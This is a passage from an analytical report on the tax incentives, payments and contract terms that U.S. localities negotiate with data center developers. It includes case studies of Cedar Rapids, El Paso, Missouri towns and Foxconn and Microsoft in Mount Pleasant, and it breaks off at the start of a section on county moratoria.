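In January 2025 the Cedar Rapids City Council approved an agreement with the developer QTS for a data center campus of at least two phases costing at least $750 million. The city estimated that the campus would generate $1 billion in property tax over the life of the rebates, and that QTS would get $529 million of it back (Baranowski, 2025, *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement*). QTS would pay $300,000 a year for each phase into a "community betterment fund" for up to 20 years, capped at $18 million.

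The $529 million rebate covers only the first two phases, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project*. Those phases would pay the fund at most $12 million, or 2.3 percent of the rebate. Dividing $18 million by $529 million gives 3.4 percent, which overstates the share because the two figures describe different projects.

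QTS's payments to the fund fell further as a percentage of its rebate in December 2025, when the council unanimously approved an amended agreement for up to seven phases. City staff presented the amendment mainly as a way to add the separate companies that will each own a building. The Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow* reports new estimates of $2 billion in property tax, with up to $1 billion going back to QTS. The cap on payments to the fund stayed at $18 million, which three phases would reach, so phases four to seven would increase the rebate but not the payments. If QTS received the full $1 billion, it would pay the fund 1.8 percent of its rebate. Without the cap, it would pay $42 million for seven phases.

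The fund is only a small part of what local governments get. Under the January estimate, they keep $471 million in property tax. QTS also pays about $17 million to extend water and sewer lines to its buildings and on to a street where the city expects growth. Mayor Tiffany O'Donnell argued that QTS would otherwise have picked another city, and that the project would yield "conservatively $100 million per year" once the rebates end. Her figure is about twice the yearly average in the January estimate but close to the average for seven phases.

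Whether the rebate was worth giving depends on how likely QTS was to build elsewhere without it. Call that probability *p*. With the rebate, local governments get 471 plus 12 from the fund, or $483 million. Without it, they would collect the whole $1,000 million if QTS came and nothing if it did not, which is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,000 on average. The rebate comes out ahead if

483 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which means *p* > 0.52

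O'Donnell said the city was "thinking past 20 years". Suppose the campus then pays full tax for another 20 years at $50 million a year. The comparison becomes 1,483 against (1 − *p*) × 2,000, and the rebate comes out ahead if *p* is above 0.26. Since money that arrives in 2050 is worth less than money today, the real threshold is somewhere between the two. (The sum also leaves out the 75 percent of electricity franchise fees that the city will rebate, and the cost of serving the campus.)

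The Upjohn Institute's estimates imply that incentives in general change a firm's choice 2 to 25 percent of the time, and Georgia's auditors estimated 30 percent for the state's data center exemption. At those rates, Cedar Rapids roughly breaks even over the long term and loses money over the short term. But a firm can move to the next city more easily than to the next state, so *p*, the probability that the incentive changes its choice, may well be higher for a city. O'Donnell could be right about QTS, but the council was relying on a probability that only QTS could estimate well.

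### Missouri's bonds and payments

Liberty, Missouri, which is not among the ten, did better on the federation's test but is still far from full repayment. It gave the developer Metrobloks $202.7 million in tax abatements over 25 years and gets $28 million in return, or about 14 percent, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026).

The structure of Missouri deals can make them look much larger than they are. Under a state law known as Chapter 100, a city or county issues bonds, takes legal title to the developer's equipment and leases it back. Because a government owns the equipment, the developer owes no ordinary property tax on it and instead makes negotiated payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs). Warrenton, with 8,429 residents at the 2020 census, would issue $85 billion in bonds, which the federation notes is roughly $10 million per resident.

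The bond total is closer to a ceiling on how much equipment can pass through the arrangement than to the value of the tax break, so the comparison is misleading. For a Google campus in Montgomery County, Missouri, the county plans to issue up to $100 billion in bonds. KMIZ's *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) puts the tax saving at $1.62 billion to $2.19 billion over 25 years, which is very large but about 2 percent of the bonds.

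In Warrenton, the developer would pay most taxing bodies 25 percent of the equipment tax they would otherwise receive. The ambulance and fire districts would get 100 percent without negotiating, because state law lets them insist on full reimbursement. The developer would also pay $45 million to the sheriff's department, $30 million to the emergency services board, $4 million to the city and $100,000 to the school district. The school district presumably gets the 25 percent rate too, so it seems to have done worst.

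Festus, Missouri, abates all of the data center's equipment tax for five years, 95 percent for the next ten and 75 percent for the last ten, an average of 88 percent. The developer, CRG, pays full tax on land and buildings. The $40 million in community payments and $5 million for a fire station depend on CRG getting the abatement. The Jefferson County Leader reported a forecast of $89 million in property tax and payments in lieu of taxes for the city over 25 years, and $800 million for all the taxing districts. Malone, explaining the agreement, said a data center could go ahead without it, leaving the city without its protections. If so, Festus had less bargaining power than its ability to sign or refuse the agreement would suggest.

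### Hosts that gave no local tax break

St. Louis will charge the developer of a data center beside its old Armory a community payment of $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in all. The city has promised no tax abatement, and a summary of the project's terms puts projected local tax revenue at $432 million over ten years, about 27 times the payment. If the city had abated a tenth of that tax in exchange for the payment, it would have given up about $43 million to get almost $16 million.

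Frederick County's agreement contains no abatement either, and the developer will contribute more than $110 million for schools, parks, a fire engine, farmland preservation and other listed projects. The county can move money among these projects without asking the developer. The developer must also publicly support any future state bill to tax data center equipment, including its own, as business property. In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the development.

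Frederick County and St. Louis may have bargained better than Cedar Rapids, or they may have had better sites. Frederick County is across the Potomac River from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the country. In Slattery's auction a better site wins with a smaller subsidy, so Frederick's negotiators could have won those terms without special skill. St. Louis had a different advantage. The city's *Data Center Permit Approved* explains that St. Louis owns an aging water system, and that a big new customer would pay some of the repair costs that existing customers now bear. That gave the city a reason to want the project without giving up tax for it.

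St. Louis, Festus, Warrenton, Liberty and Montgomery County all negotiated under Missouri law, but their equipment tax breaks ranged from nothing to 88 percent, so state law can't explain the differences. Differences in site, developer or year still could. Separating the effect of bargaining from that of location would require a record of each firm's second choice, which Slattery had for the states. With ten agreements and no comparison group, the federation's study can show that some hosts obtained much better terms than others, but not why.

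### What El Paso's contract requires

The federation concludes in its summary that none of the agreements contains a binding jobs requirement, but its entries for El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis describe penalties for missing a jobs target. Meta, which is building the El Paso campus, also wrote in a letter to the city council that its agreements "commit" it to invest at least $800 million and create 50 full-time jobs (Meta, 2026).

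The City of El Paso negotiated its *380 Economic Development Program Agreement* in 2023 with Wurldwide LLC, a Meta company. If the company meets the agreement's conditions on jobs and investment, the city pays back 80 percent of the company's property tax each year. The company has no duty to build the data center or create the jobs, and the contract expressly leaves it free to miss the jobs target. It can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

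The rebate falls by eight percentage points for each job below the target of 50. With 45 jobs, the company gets back 40 percent of its tax instead of 80, and with 40 or fewer it gets nothing for that year. Each missing job costs the company a tenth of the full rebate, probably much more than the cost of filling the job, so a company that wants the money will employ 50 people.

The target itself is weak. The 50 jobs cover all five possible phases, which would cost at least a combined $4 billion. The company has five years from signing to begin clearing the land, seven years from the start of building work to finish the first phase, and four more years to fill the jobs. Filling them could therefore have taken 16 years or more, although work has already begun. The City of El Paso's *Data Centers* web page repeats Meta's description of the jobs as "high-wage", but the contract requires only the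 area's median wage, with a floor of $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year for a 40-hour week.

The rebate has no ceiling. A phase must cost at least $800 million to qualify but can cost any amount above that, and the company has to document only the first $800 million. Saline Township's abatement grew ninefold because of the same gap. The city estimates that the incentive, including the county's share, will be worth about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for five. Good Jobs First estimates the total at $687.6 million. The actual amount will depend on how much the company spends.

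The city's web page also describes the incentive as lasting 15 years for each phase, including an abatement of up to ten years. Under the contract, 15 yearly rebates begin after a separate ten-year abatement ends, for a total of 25 years.

### Wording that commits the developer to little

In the El Paso contract, the company "intends to use commercially reasonable efforts" to spend a portion of its construction budget with local businesses. This common legal standard roughly means trying as hard as a sensible business would while still looking after its own interests, and a court can sometimes enforce it. The El Paso clause removes the duty, however, because the spending is at the company's discretion and spending nothing would not count as a default.

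In Marysville, the developer and the city agreed to cooperate on road and traffic problems in a "commercially reasonable" manner. The federation thinks this wording is too open to interpretation to make the developer act.

Agreements also often give estimates instead of binding commitments. Marysville's agreement forecasts about 50 jobs and a $4 million payroll by the end of 2036, and describes both as good-faith estimates. Pima County's lists projected contributions by sector, which the developer will pay at its sole discretion. This can be reasonable, since a developer without a tenant can't know how many people the tenant will employ, and a firm that risks damages for every missed forecast will forecast less. St. Louis's terms still protect the city against optimistic forecasts by requiring the developer to pay liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance, if hiring or yearly tax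 revenue falls below the agreed level.

Of the 200 permanent jobs St. Louis expects, 150 are in the Armory, which the developer will turn into offices. The data center itself seems to account for about 50, similar to the other data centers.

A third kind of wording postpones the decision. Lancaster's agreement calls for two later plans, one for hiring, with local workforce percentages and a living wage guarantee, and one for electronic waste. Festus signed before settling its water terms. According to the Jefferson Review's *Festus Data Center Agreement Moves to Final Vote Monday*, the parties have 180 days to write a plan for where the water will come from and what new capacity is needed. Postponing is reasonable when the engineering isn't finished, but the host then has to negotiate the details after giving the developer what it wanted.

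### Water, power and noise

Lancaster has the clearest water term, a limit of 20,000 gallons a day, which is about what 100 El Paso households use. A daily limit suits the problem because a data center that cools by evaporation can use many times its average on the hottest day, when everyone else needs water too. A yearly average would hide that peak. In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) found that peak-day cooling demand at ten American sites ranged from 0.2 percent to 134 percent of what the local utility could deliver.

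El Paso limits water use in a separate contract with the water utility rather than in its economic agreement, so the federation's entry can make the city look careless. The contract allows up to 300,000 gallons a day in the first tier and 2.5 million at full size, 125 times Lancaster's figure. Hosts often spread a deal over several contracts, so a term missing from one may be in another.

Frederick County negotiated the most elaborate water terms. The developer will pay for a system that supplies up to 5.3 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for cooling. When the system opens, the developer's allowance of drinking water falls from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000.

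The federation found no agreement that caps electricity use. Lancaster's developers promised to use only power from clean sources, but the agreement does not state how much they will use. In Pima County the developer will buy renewable energy credits to match its consumption, and if it doesn't, the county can ask for a meeting and then for nonbinding mediation. St. Louis set a maximum power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity use to its computers' use, of 1.25. Cooling and other overheads may therefore use no more than a quarter as much electricity as the computers.

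Frederick County obtained a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, where its zoning would have allowed 70. The developer in Festus agreed to a limit of 60 decibels at the nearest homes, which the city code already required. An agreement that repeats existing law gives the host a second way to enforce it but no new protection. Lancaster's agreement has a long noise section with no decibel limit, and the city can complain only once every two years.

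### Checking and enforcing the terms

A limit is useful only if the host can find out whether the firm is complying. St. Louis will get yearly reports on electricity, water and waste heat, and a yearly noise report from an outside firm. El Paso can inspect the site once in each year that the company files a report, with 30 days' notice. The city can send two employees, and the company may escort them and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. In DeKalb, when someone requests public records about the project, the developers can review the documents first and black out passages or refuse to release them.

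Remedies vary even more. If Meta's company breaks the El Paso agreement and doesn't fix the problem, the city can usually only end the agreement for the phase concerned. The company keeps the rebates it has already received, unless a court convicts it of a pattern of employing undocumented workers. If the city breaks the agreement, the company can ask a court to order the city to carry it out.

The city pays each rebate only after the company has paid that year's tax, which makes the deal less one-sided than it looks. If the company never builds, the city owes no rebate. The city could also stop future rebates by ending the agreement. That threat should keep the company careful while large rebates are still to come, but it gives the city little protection in the last years of the deal.

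If Marysville's data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100 percent of the tax for that year and the two years before, and a lien on the property secures the debt. This clawback covers only three years of a 15-year exemption. Lancaster's money is the safest because a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, backs the developers' $20 million.

Enforcement also depends on who is responsible for keeping the promise. Many of the agreements let the developer transfer its obligations to an affiliate or a buyer without the host's consent. In Marysville, the original developer is no longer liable once it gives notice. Frederick County's agreement requires the county's consent for any transfer, though the county can't withhold it unreasonably, and the obligations bind whoever owns the land. Hosts dealing with shell companies have the most reason to want a clause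 like Frederick County's.

### Terms that states and utilities set

Local officials negotiate only part of what a firm receives. Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) notes that these laws follow no standard template. Iowa's exemption requires an investment of $200 million within six years, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue's *Data Centers*, so QTS could probably claim it on top of its rebate from Cedar Rapids. Kansas passed a 20-year exemption in 2025 for data centers costing more than $250 million.

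In Missouri, a new data center that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs pays no state or local sales tax on its equipment, building materials and utilities for up to 15 years. Because the exemption covers local tax, a city can lose revenue that its negotiators never offered. Local deals can also depend on the state's decision. In Warrenton, the $30 million for the emergency services board depends on the state approving the developer's exemption.

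The cost of these laws has been hard to predict. Missouri expected its program to cost just over $1 million when it began in 2015, according to *Data Centers Without Guardrails Can Cost State and Local Governments Billions* by the Missouri Budget Project, which opposes the exemption in its present form. Ten states now lose more than $100 million a year each, and Georgia loses more than $400 million, Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits From a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* reports. An estimate from 2015 could hardly have allowed for AI, but the laws don't cap the total, so the states took the whole risk of the forecast being wrong.

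Cities also have little control over power terms. El Paso's electric utility has asked Texas regulators to approve a 366-megawatt gas plant, and the city acknowledges on its web page that the data center's effect on electricity rates is uncertain. The city can take part in the case as an outside party but can't decide who pays for the plant. An early-exit charge, like the one Wisconsin's regulator strengthened in Meta's Beaver Dam contract, matters to other customers because a utility spends decades paying off equipment it builds for one large user. A local agreement can include a clause like the one in Festus, which makes the developer pay for any expansion of the electrical system through its own agreement with the utility.

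### The revenue that hosts expect

Supporters of these deals mostly cite tax revenue, and the sums are large for local budgets. St. Louis expects to receive $27.4 million in the first year. The City of El Paso (2026) forecasts more than $400 million for itself over 25 years, and more than $1 billion for other local taxing bodies.

El Paso's $417 million figure assumes five phases, each bringing the city $83.4 million in net collections, according to the city's web page. Meta is building the first phase and may never build the other four. The contract secures none of that revenue, and $83.4 million is the better number to compare with the first phase's $110 million incentive, although the incentive includes the county's share and the revenue figure does not. The city owned the land and collected no tax on it before, so even the smaller sum is a gain if Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

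Other hosts hope to follow the example of Loudoun County, which has more than 25 million square feet of data centers in operation and another 4 million under construction. The federation cautions that the county has unusual assets, above all the dense fiber-optic network that developed after the internet company AOL arrived in 1997. A county without such a network can't assume that the industry will keep expanding there once its tax breaks end.

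One local official whom the federation interviewed thought incentives were necessary to attract data centers at all, but warned against giving away "the store".

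## How bargaining power shifts after signing: Foxconn in Wisconsin

A host that gave away too much at signing may still hope to get some of it back once the firm has built. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist who studied companies that mined and drilled abroad, explained in the early 1970s why that hope can be reasonable. Before a company digs a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host country offers generous terms. Afterward the mine can't move, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract, knowing that the company will usually stay as long as the mine covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms start to go out of date once the company has invested.

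### Who spends first

The campus in the first section created 100 units of value after all costs. The firm could get 60 elsewhere and the host could get 10 from leaving the land alone, so an even split of the remaining 30 gave the firm 75 and the host 25. Suppose those costs included 50 that the firm spent on a building it can't move. Once the building stands, that 50 is already spent, so the campus will produce 150 after its remaining costs. If the host can then reopen the deal, they have 80 to split evenly (150 − 60 − 10), which gives the firm 100 and the host 50. After subtracting the 50 it spent on the building, the firm is left with 50 instead of 75.

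The firm could have had 60 elsewhere, so it would not have built if it had foreseen this. Firms therefore ask for contracts that stop the host from reopening the deal, and a host may gain by agreeing to one.

The same thing can happen to the host. Suppose it spends 30 on land, roads and water pipes that only this firm will use, and the firm reopens the deal before building anything. The campus will produce 130 and there are 60 units to share, so the host gets 40. After subtracting the 30 it spent, the host has 10, the same as if it had never met the firm.

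The loss is smaller if another firm wants the land. If a second firm would pay 20 for the prepared site, the host's outside option rises to 30 and the host ends up with 20.

### What Foxconn, the state and the village promised

In July 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for assembling iPhones, announced a $10 billion factory for large display screens in Wisconsin. It chose a site in Mount Pleasant, a village of 27,000 people in Racine County.

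That November the state signed a 15-year contract worth up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, $1.5 billion for jobs and $1.35 billion for investment, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022). Foxconn was to create 13,000 jobs, so the state offered about $219,000 a job, roughly twice the average in Slattery's data. The state would have paid much of this in cash, since a company could collect any credits that exceeded its tax bill. But the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), which runs the program, could award credits only after verifying the jobs and the investment.

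The local agreement, by contrast, required the village to acquire most of the site before Foxconn had to start its main building work. Under the text attached to Racine County's *Resolution No. 2017-82* (2017), the village had to use its options to buy land by December 29, 2017, and acquire most of the remaining parcels by August 2018. Foxconn had until January 2019 to start its main building work.

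Foxconn did take on some of the risk. It advanced $60 million for land and agreed to pay yearly special assessments (charges on property) to cover the county's land debt. It also guaranteed that its part of the site would be worth at least $1.4 billion for tax purposes. If the value fell short, Foxconn would make up the missing tax.

The village of Mount Pleasant offered homeowners 140 percent of market value and paid $50,000 an acre for vacant land, according to its *Answers to Submitted Public Questions* (2022). It could also use eminent domain, the power to take private property for a public purpose in return for compensation. Village records obtained by WPR, the state's public radio network, show just over $152 million spent on 132 properties, plus $7.9 million to relocate people.

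The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) shows that the combined debt of the village and county peaked at $350 million in 2018. That was about 15 times the village's annual budget of $23 million. By the end of 2024 the village had spent nearly $234 million on roads, water lines, sewers and the land under them, partly with the borrowed money. Press accounts of the borrowing vary widely. McGregor (2022), in *'We're stuck with this white elephant'*, reported that the village had borrowed $911 million.

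### The state cuts its contract

By the groundbreaking in June 2018, Foxconn had already changed its plans to a smaller type of factory, which it also never built. It later proposed to make ventilators, robotic coffee kiosks and electric cars. At the end of 2019 it had fewer than 300 full-time workers in Wisconsin, too few to earn any tax credits.

WEDC and Foxconn replaced the contract in April 2021 and amended it again in November 2025. The table compares the three versions with the latest results WEDC has verified, which WEDC (2025) published with the second amendment.

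| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract | 2025 amendment | Verified to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million | $1.2 billion | $717 million |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 | 2,616 | 1,242 |
| State credits | Up to $2.85 billion | Up to $80 million | Up to $96 million | $62.9 million |
| Credits per job | $219,000 | $55,000 | $37,000 | $51,000 |

Foxconn said market conditions had changed since 2017. It also wanted more freedom, because the old contract required a specific kind of screen factory and left out the Foxconn affiliate that makes networking equipment. The state wanted the power to recover every credit if Foxconn defaulted. The 2017 contract had allowed only varying levels of recovery, according to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*.

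Governor Tony Evers said the new contract would save taxpayers $2.77 billion. The state was unlikely to have paid most of that money anyway, since it would have owed it only for jobs and investment that hardly anyone still expected. The state gained more from the lower price per job and the stronger clawback.

The talks partly fit Vernon's account. Foxconn had put more than $200 million into buildings in 2018 and 2019 without earning a credit, while the state had paid none and could wait. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state assembly, complained that Foxconn was making concessions because it had its "backs up against the wall", according to WPR's *New State Deal With Foxconn Shrinks Tax Breaks From Billions To $80M*. But Foxconn gained too. The new contract did not require any particular product, and it offered up to $19.7 million in recognition of the earlier buildings. The change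 was also public, unlike Texas's quiet contract amendments. WEDC's board voted on it, and Evers announced the terms within hours.

Paying only for results protected the state when the promised factory wasn't built, but this approach works only as well as the measure of results. Foxconn needed 747 eligible employees to earn any credits for 2021, and it had 768. The Verge had reported in 2020 that some Foxconn workers in Wisconsin didn't know what their jobs were. The state's auditors found that WEDC had followed the rules when it checked Foxconn's payroll, but those rules cover pay, benefits and place of work, not whether the work is useful.

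### A village that could not leave

The 2021 state contract left Foxconn's local agreement unchanged but saved the village money. The village had promised Foxconn a $100 million grant tied to the job targets in the 2017 state contract, and it took the position that Foxconn could no longer qualify once that contract was replaced.

Otherwise Mount Pleasant was a host that had spent first. It had bought the land, built the roads and borrowed the money, and it needed Foxconn's payments to service the debt. The state had backed 40 percent of the local debt with a moral obligation pledge, meaning that it intended to help but had no legal duty to pay. If Foxconn defaulted, the village planned to seize the company's land and buildings, which it valued at more than $520 million in 2022, but nobody knew who else would want them. Lawrence Tabak, who wrote a book about the project, told McGregor that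 the village could not pay off the debt if Foxconn stopped paying.

Foxconn's property was worth only $410 million in January 2025, down from $589 million a year earlier. The village could therefore charge it tax on the $990 million shortfall, or about $15.5 million for 2026 at the local rate of $15.62 per $1,000. Foxconn had kept paying, with $14.3 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026). With ordinary property tax and the special assessment, the 2025 total was about $31 million.

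This guarantee did more for the village than any promise about jobs. Foxconn owed the money whether or not it had a use for the factory, and the sum was tiny for a company with $181 billion in annual revenue. The guarantee's value depended on Foxconn's finances, because a small developer that had signed the same clause might have gone bankrupt instead of paying.

The make-up payments are also a smaller penalty than they look, because they end once the property in the district's three main areas is worth $2 billion. The village expects that to happen after 2026 because of buildings Microsoft is putting up on land once meant for Foxconn.

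According to the village's projection, the district repaid the $60 million advance and $10.7 million of the assessments in 2023, using what Microsoft paid for land. The village expects the district to repay the other $81 million of assessments and all $44.8 million of make-up payments between 2033 and 2038 from taxes, mostly Microsoft's, provided the district first holds three years of debt payments in reserve. The village calls these sums reimbursements without naming who gets them, but they match what Foxconn paid in. They include no interest, so if the projection holds, Foxconn will in effect have made an interest-free loan of about $197 million.

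### Microsoft buys the land

The village still owned most of the empty land but couldn't freely sell it, because the 2017 agreement gave Foxconn rights to acquire it. Foxconn's companies were parties to Racine County's *Implementation Agreement to Enable a Third-Party Project in Area III*, which opened part of the site to another company. For the next sale, Foxconn gave up its rights to the land Microsoft wanted, and the village kept $16 million it would otherwise have owed Foxconn, according to Trade and Industry Development's *Microsoft Plans to Expand Investment in Mount Pleasant with New Data Centers*.

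Officials had already been looking for another company. Intel considered the site for a $20 billion chip factory before choosing Ohio. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy about 315 acres for just over $50 million, or $159,000 an acre, more than three times the price per acre the village had paid for vacant land. Within a year its purchases had reached 1,363 acres for $225.8 million, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Does Microsoft’s Data Center Make the Foxconn Fail Worth it?*. Of that, $76 million, or about $187,000 an acre, went to a family that had refused to sell its 407 acres for Foxconn's project.

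Microsoft was the second buyer in the arithmetic above. The land was next to an interstate highway and had water, sewers and power, so it was useful to another company, and that rescued the village. The county executive, Jonathan Delagrave, says the county would never have attracted Microsoft without Foxconn. He may be right, but officials in 2017 were preparing for a screen factory, and the AI boom was good luck. The families who had sold under the threat of eminent domain did not benefit when the price rose.

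The village and county also bargained differently the second time. Racine County's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Development Agreement* (2023) lets them buy the land back at the original price if Microsoft doesn't start building by agreed dates. Microsoft also pays up to $750,000 for the village's outside lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, the kind of help Saline Township lacked.

In return, Microsoft would get back 42 percent of the property tax on its new buildings, up to $5 million a year. The village would pay only in years when the district had covered its debts, and unpaid amounts would carry over. The cap proved valuable because Microsoft originally planned to spend at least $1 billion, and its first two data centers will cost $7.3 billion. Saline's tax break had no such limit, so it grew with the project.

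Microsoft states in the agreement that the project "would not be undertaken" without the assistance. This is an exit threat written into a contract, and there are reasons to doubt it. Microsoft's law firm, Husch Blackwell, says it tried to qualify the site for "all the incentives allowed by law", which any company would do whether or not it needed them. According to the county development corporation's *Microsoft Expansion Fact Sheet* (RCEDC, 2023), Microsoft promised to spend billions more seven months after the first agreement and did not ask for further incentives. It also guaranteed another $1.4 billion of taxable value by 2028.

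### Why Microsoft gave up $5 million a year

Microsoft finished its first data center in Mount Pleasant in the summer of 2026. On September 28 the village announced that the company had just qualified for the $5 million incentive and would give it up. The village instead pays the $5 million to the county's development corporation, which keeps about $100,000 and returns $4.9 million. According to the village's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, it will use the money to hold down property taxes and to buy things like fire trucks without borrowing.

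The roundabout route probably matters, because taxes collected inside the district normally have to pay for the district's costs. If Microsoft had declined the incentive, the money might have stayed in the district to repay debt and, eventually, Foxconn. Once the development corporation returns the money to the village, the village can spend it on anything. But the district collects all the property tax on the new buildings, including the part that schools and the county would otherwise receive, and the announcement gives them no direct share.

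Vernon's idea may explain Microsoft's decision. The company had billions of dollars fixed in place and could not easily leave, so the village could ask for more. But the village could not withdraw the incentive under the contract, and neither side has described such a demand.

The village did control approval of the expansion Microsoft wanted next. According to Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, neighbors sued over noise in July. On October 14, about two weeks after the announcement, the village's plan commission unanimously approved a revised expansion with seven data centers instead of nine but more floor space, a total of 5.8 million square feet. Microsoft is also planning a campus in Kenosha, eight miles away. These plans give it good reason to keep local officials and voters on its side.

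The timing is weak evidence for this explanation, however, because the decision followed a company-wide promise. Under its Community-First AI Infrastructure Initiative, Microsoft promised to give up local property tax incentives wherever it operates, including places where it has little to lose by leaving. It made this promise in the same year it stopped signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments, when secrecy and tax breaks were turning residents against data centers. Microsoft seems more likely to have been protecting its future sites everywhere than responding to power Mount Pleasant had gained over it.

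Microsoft gave up little by forgoing the payments. At $5 million a year, they are less than 0.1% of what it is spending on the first two buildings, though the village had expected to pay $115 million by 2039. The village has not announced a change to the contract, so it is unclear whether a later management at Microsoft could ask for the payments again.

### Buildings that stay and chips that don't

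An AI data center is only partly like Vernon's mine. The building, cooling system and grid connection stay where they are, but the chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, and the firm could in principle truck them to another site. Each time the firm replaces the chips, it can again threaten to install the new ones elsewhere.

The threat to leave is weaker where firms wait years for a grid connection. A firm that has one will not give it up lightly, and an empty building with power is valuable to other firms still waiting. A firm with several campuses could still put its newest chips elsewhere and let one site decline without formally leaving.

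States have already begun to act as Vernon predicted. When Washington State ended its tax exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers, it made staying more expensive for firms that had already built there. If every state did this, no firm would gain by moving, so threatening to leave would save firms less than they lost.

Where local taxes fall on equipment, the host's revenue drops as the chips age and recovers only if the firm buys new ones. Mount Pleasant's agreement with Microsoft counts only tax on real property, so the village's income depends on the buildings. Buildings can lose value too, as Foxconn's did. A guaranteed minimum value protects a host that has borrowed against a data center's tax revenue better than a forecast does, especially if the guarantee lasts as long as the debt.

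### Clauses that freeze the rules

Besides changing taxes, a host can reopen a bargain by tightening its noise limits, restricting water use or rezoning land that a firm has bought for its next building. Some developers therefore ask for a clause that freezes the rules as they stood at signing.

DeKalb, Illinois, agreed that ordinances and codes passed after it approved the project will not apply to the developers unless they choose to accept them. The developers could therefore ignore tighter noise rules adopted in response to fan noise, while taking advantage of any rule the city later loosens.

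The agreement that froze Frederick County's zoning defines "Impairing Actions" as any county zoning, regulatory or legislative act that reduces density, restricts use or otherwise undermines the developer's ability to build. Any such act automatically breaches the agreement and pauses all the developer's deadlines for as long as it lasts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The county has 60 days to fix the problem. The developer can then seek damages, but both sides must try nonbinding arbitration before going to court.

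Such clauses can help the host. In the arithmetic above, a firm that expects the host to reopen the deal will not build, so a host that can bind itself can ask for more at the start. Frederick County probably could not have obtained its contributions, noise limit and recycled-water system if it had remained free to block the project the following year.

The host knows least about living beside a data center when it signs, but that is when it has to judge which rules it will want later. Elected officials also bind their successors, including any who win office because they oppose the project. Reopening tax incentives after five years, as the federation advises, would leave the host freer to change its terms, but a developer that expects less certainty will presumably offer less in return.

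A host could freeze only the rules that decide whether the firm can build, such as those on density and permitted use, and stay free to change those on noise, water and safety. Mount Pleasant gave up even less. Its 2023 agreement requires Microsoft to follow the village's zoning and building codes "then in effect", meaning the rules at the time of construction. In return for its investment, Microsoft did get some control over the village's borrowing. The village needs the company's consent before it adds most kinds of new debt that would be paid ahead of Microsoft's incentive. Microsoft has since given up that incentive, and it is still building under rules that the village can change.

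## When hosts refuse: moratoria, ballot votes and state override

A firm's threat to build elsewhere puts pressure on officials who hope for the investment. Miklian argues that the threat loses much of its power where officials and voters are trying to keep a data center out, because they get their way when the firm leaves.

The campus in the first section created 100 units of value, and the firm could get 60 elsewhere. Suppose the host valued its undeveloped land at 30 instead of 10. Agreement would then add only 10 units, and an even split would give the host 35 rather than 25. If the host valued the land at more than 40, no deal could leave both sides better off.

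Bluffing also becomes riskier for the firm. Suppose it claims it could get 80 elsewhere, which leaves at most 20 for the host. A host that gets 30 from its empty land would let the firm leave, and the firm would lose a deal better than its real alternative.

All this depends on what opponents want. Some residents want to keep a project out, while others want more time or better terms. A firm's threat to leave still works on those who want better terms, because they can lose the project by asking for too much. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 30 percent of Americans said data centers worsen the quality of life nearby and 6 percent said they improve it. But in a 2025 survey by Airedale, which makes cooling equipment for data centers, 45 percent expected a good effect on their community and 19 percent a bad one. Koyama and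 colleagues also sorted 798 Reddit posts and found 2.6 against data centers for every one in favor. About a third of the opposing arguments concerned secrecy and the way officials choose sites, which a host could fix without refusing the project.

### Counties that acted before a project arrived

Miklian matched 2,191 data center projects with the 603 local restrictions, which cover 445 counties. Most of those counties were not responding to a known project, since the study found none in 256 of them. Only 147 had a project on record by the month they first acted, and in the other 42 the project came later or its date is unclear. Still, 27 percent of counties with a project had a restriction, compared with 10 percent of counties without one.

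The restrictions in the 256 counties don't show that residents ignored a threat to leave, because nobody had made one. Many of the counties may be preparing to bargain. The Federation of American Scientists found nearly the same reason behind every moratorium it reviewed. The zoning code does not mention data centers, and officials need time to study them and write rules. One official told the federation that the time is best used to study the energy infrastructure, because it affects air quality, water supply and who pays.

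After a firm announced a project, governments that restricted data centers tended to do so quickly. Among 274 counties whose first announcement Miklian could date, 33 adopted their first restriction in that month or the next five, and nine did so in the following six months. The normal monthly chance of a first restriction is about 0.1%. Comparing counties within the same calendar month, Miklian estimates that an announcement raised this chance by 1.76 percentage points during the first six months and by about 0.4 to 0.5 points after that. Still, the great majority of the 274 counties did not restrict data centers in the first six months.

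Restrictions may also spread from place to place. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new applications, and seven weeks later the city council of Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause. Waterloo residents had learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Across the country, counties seemed more likely to adopt restrictions after a neighboring county did if the same opposition group was active there, but that estimate rests on five cases and its margin of error includes zero.

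### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian compared 110 projects whose counties adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with 788 other projects. The last column adjusts for announcement month and project size.

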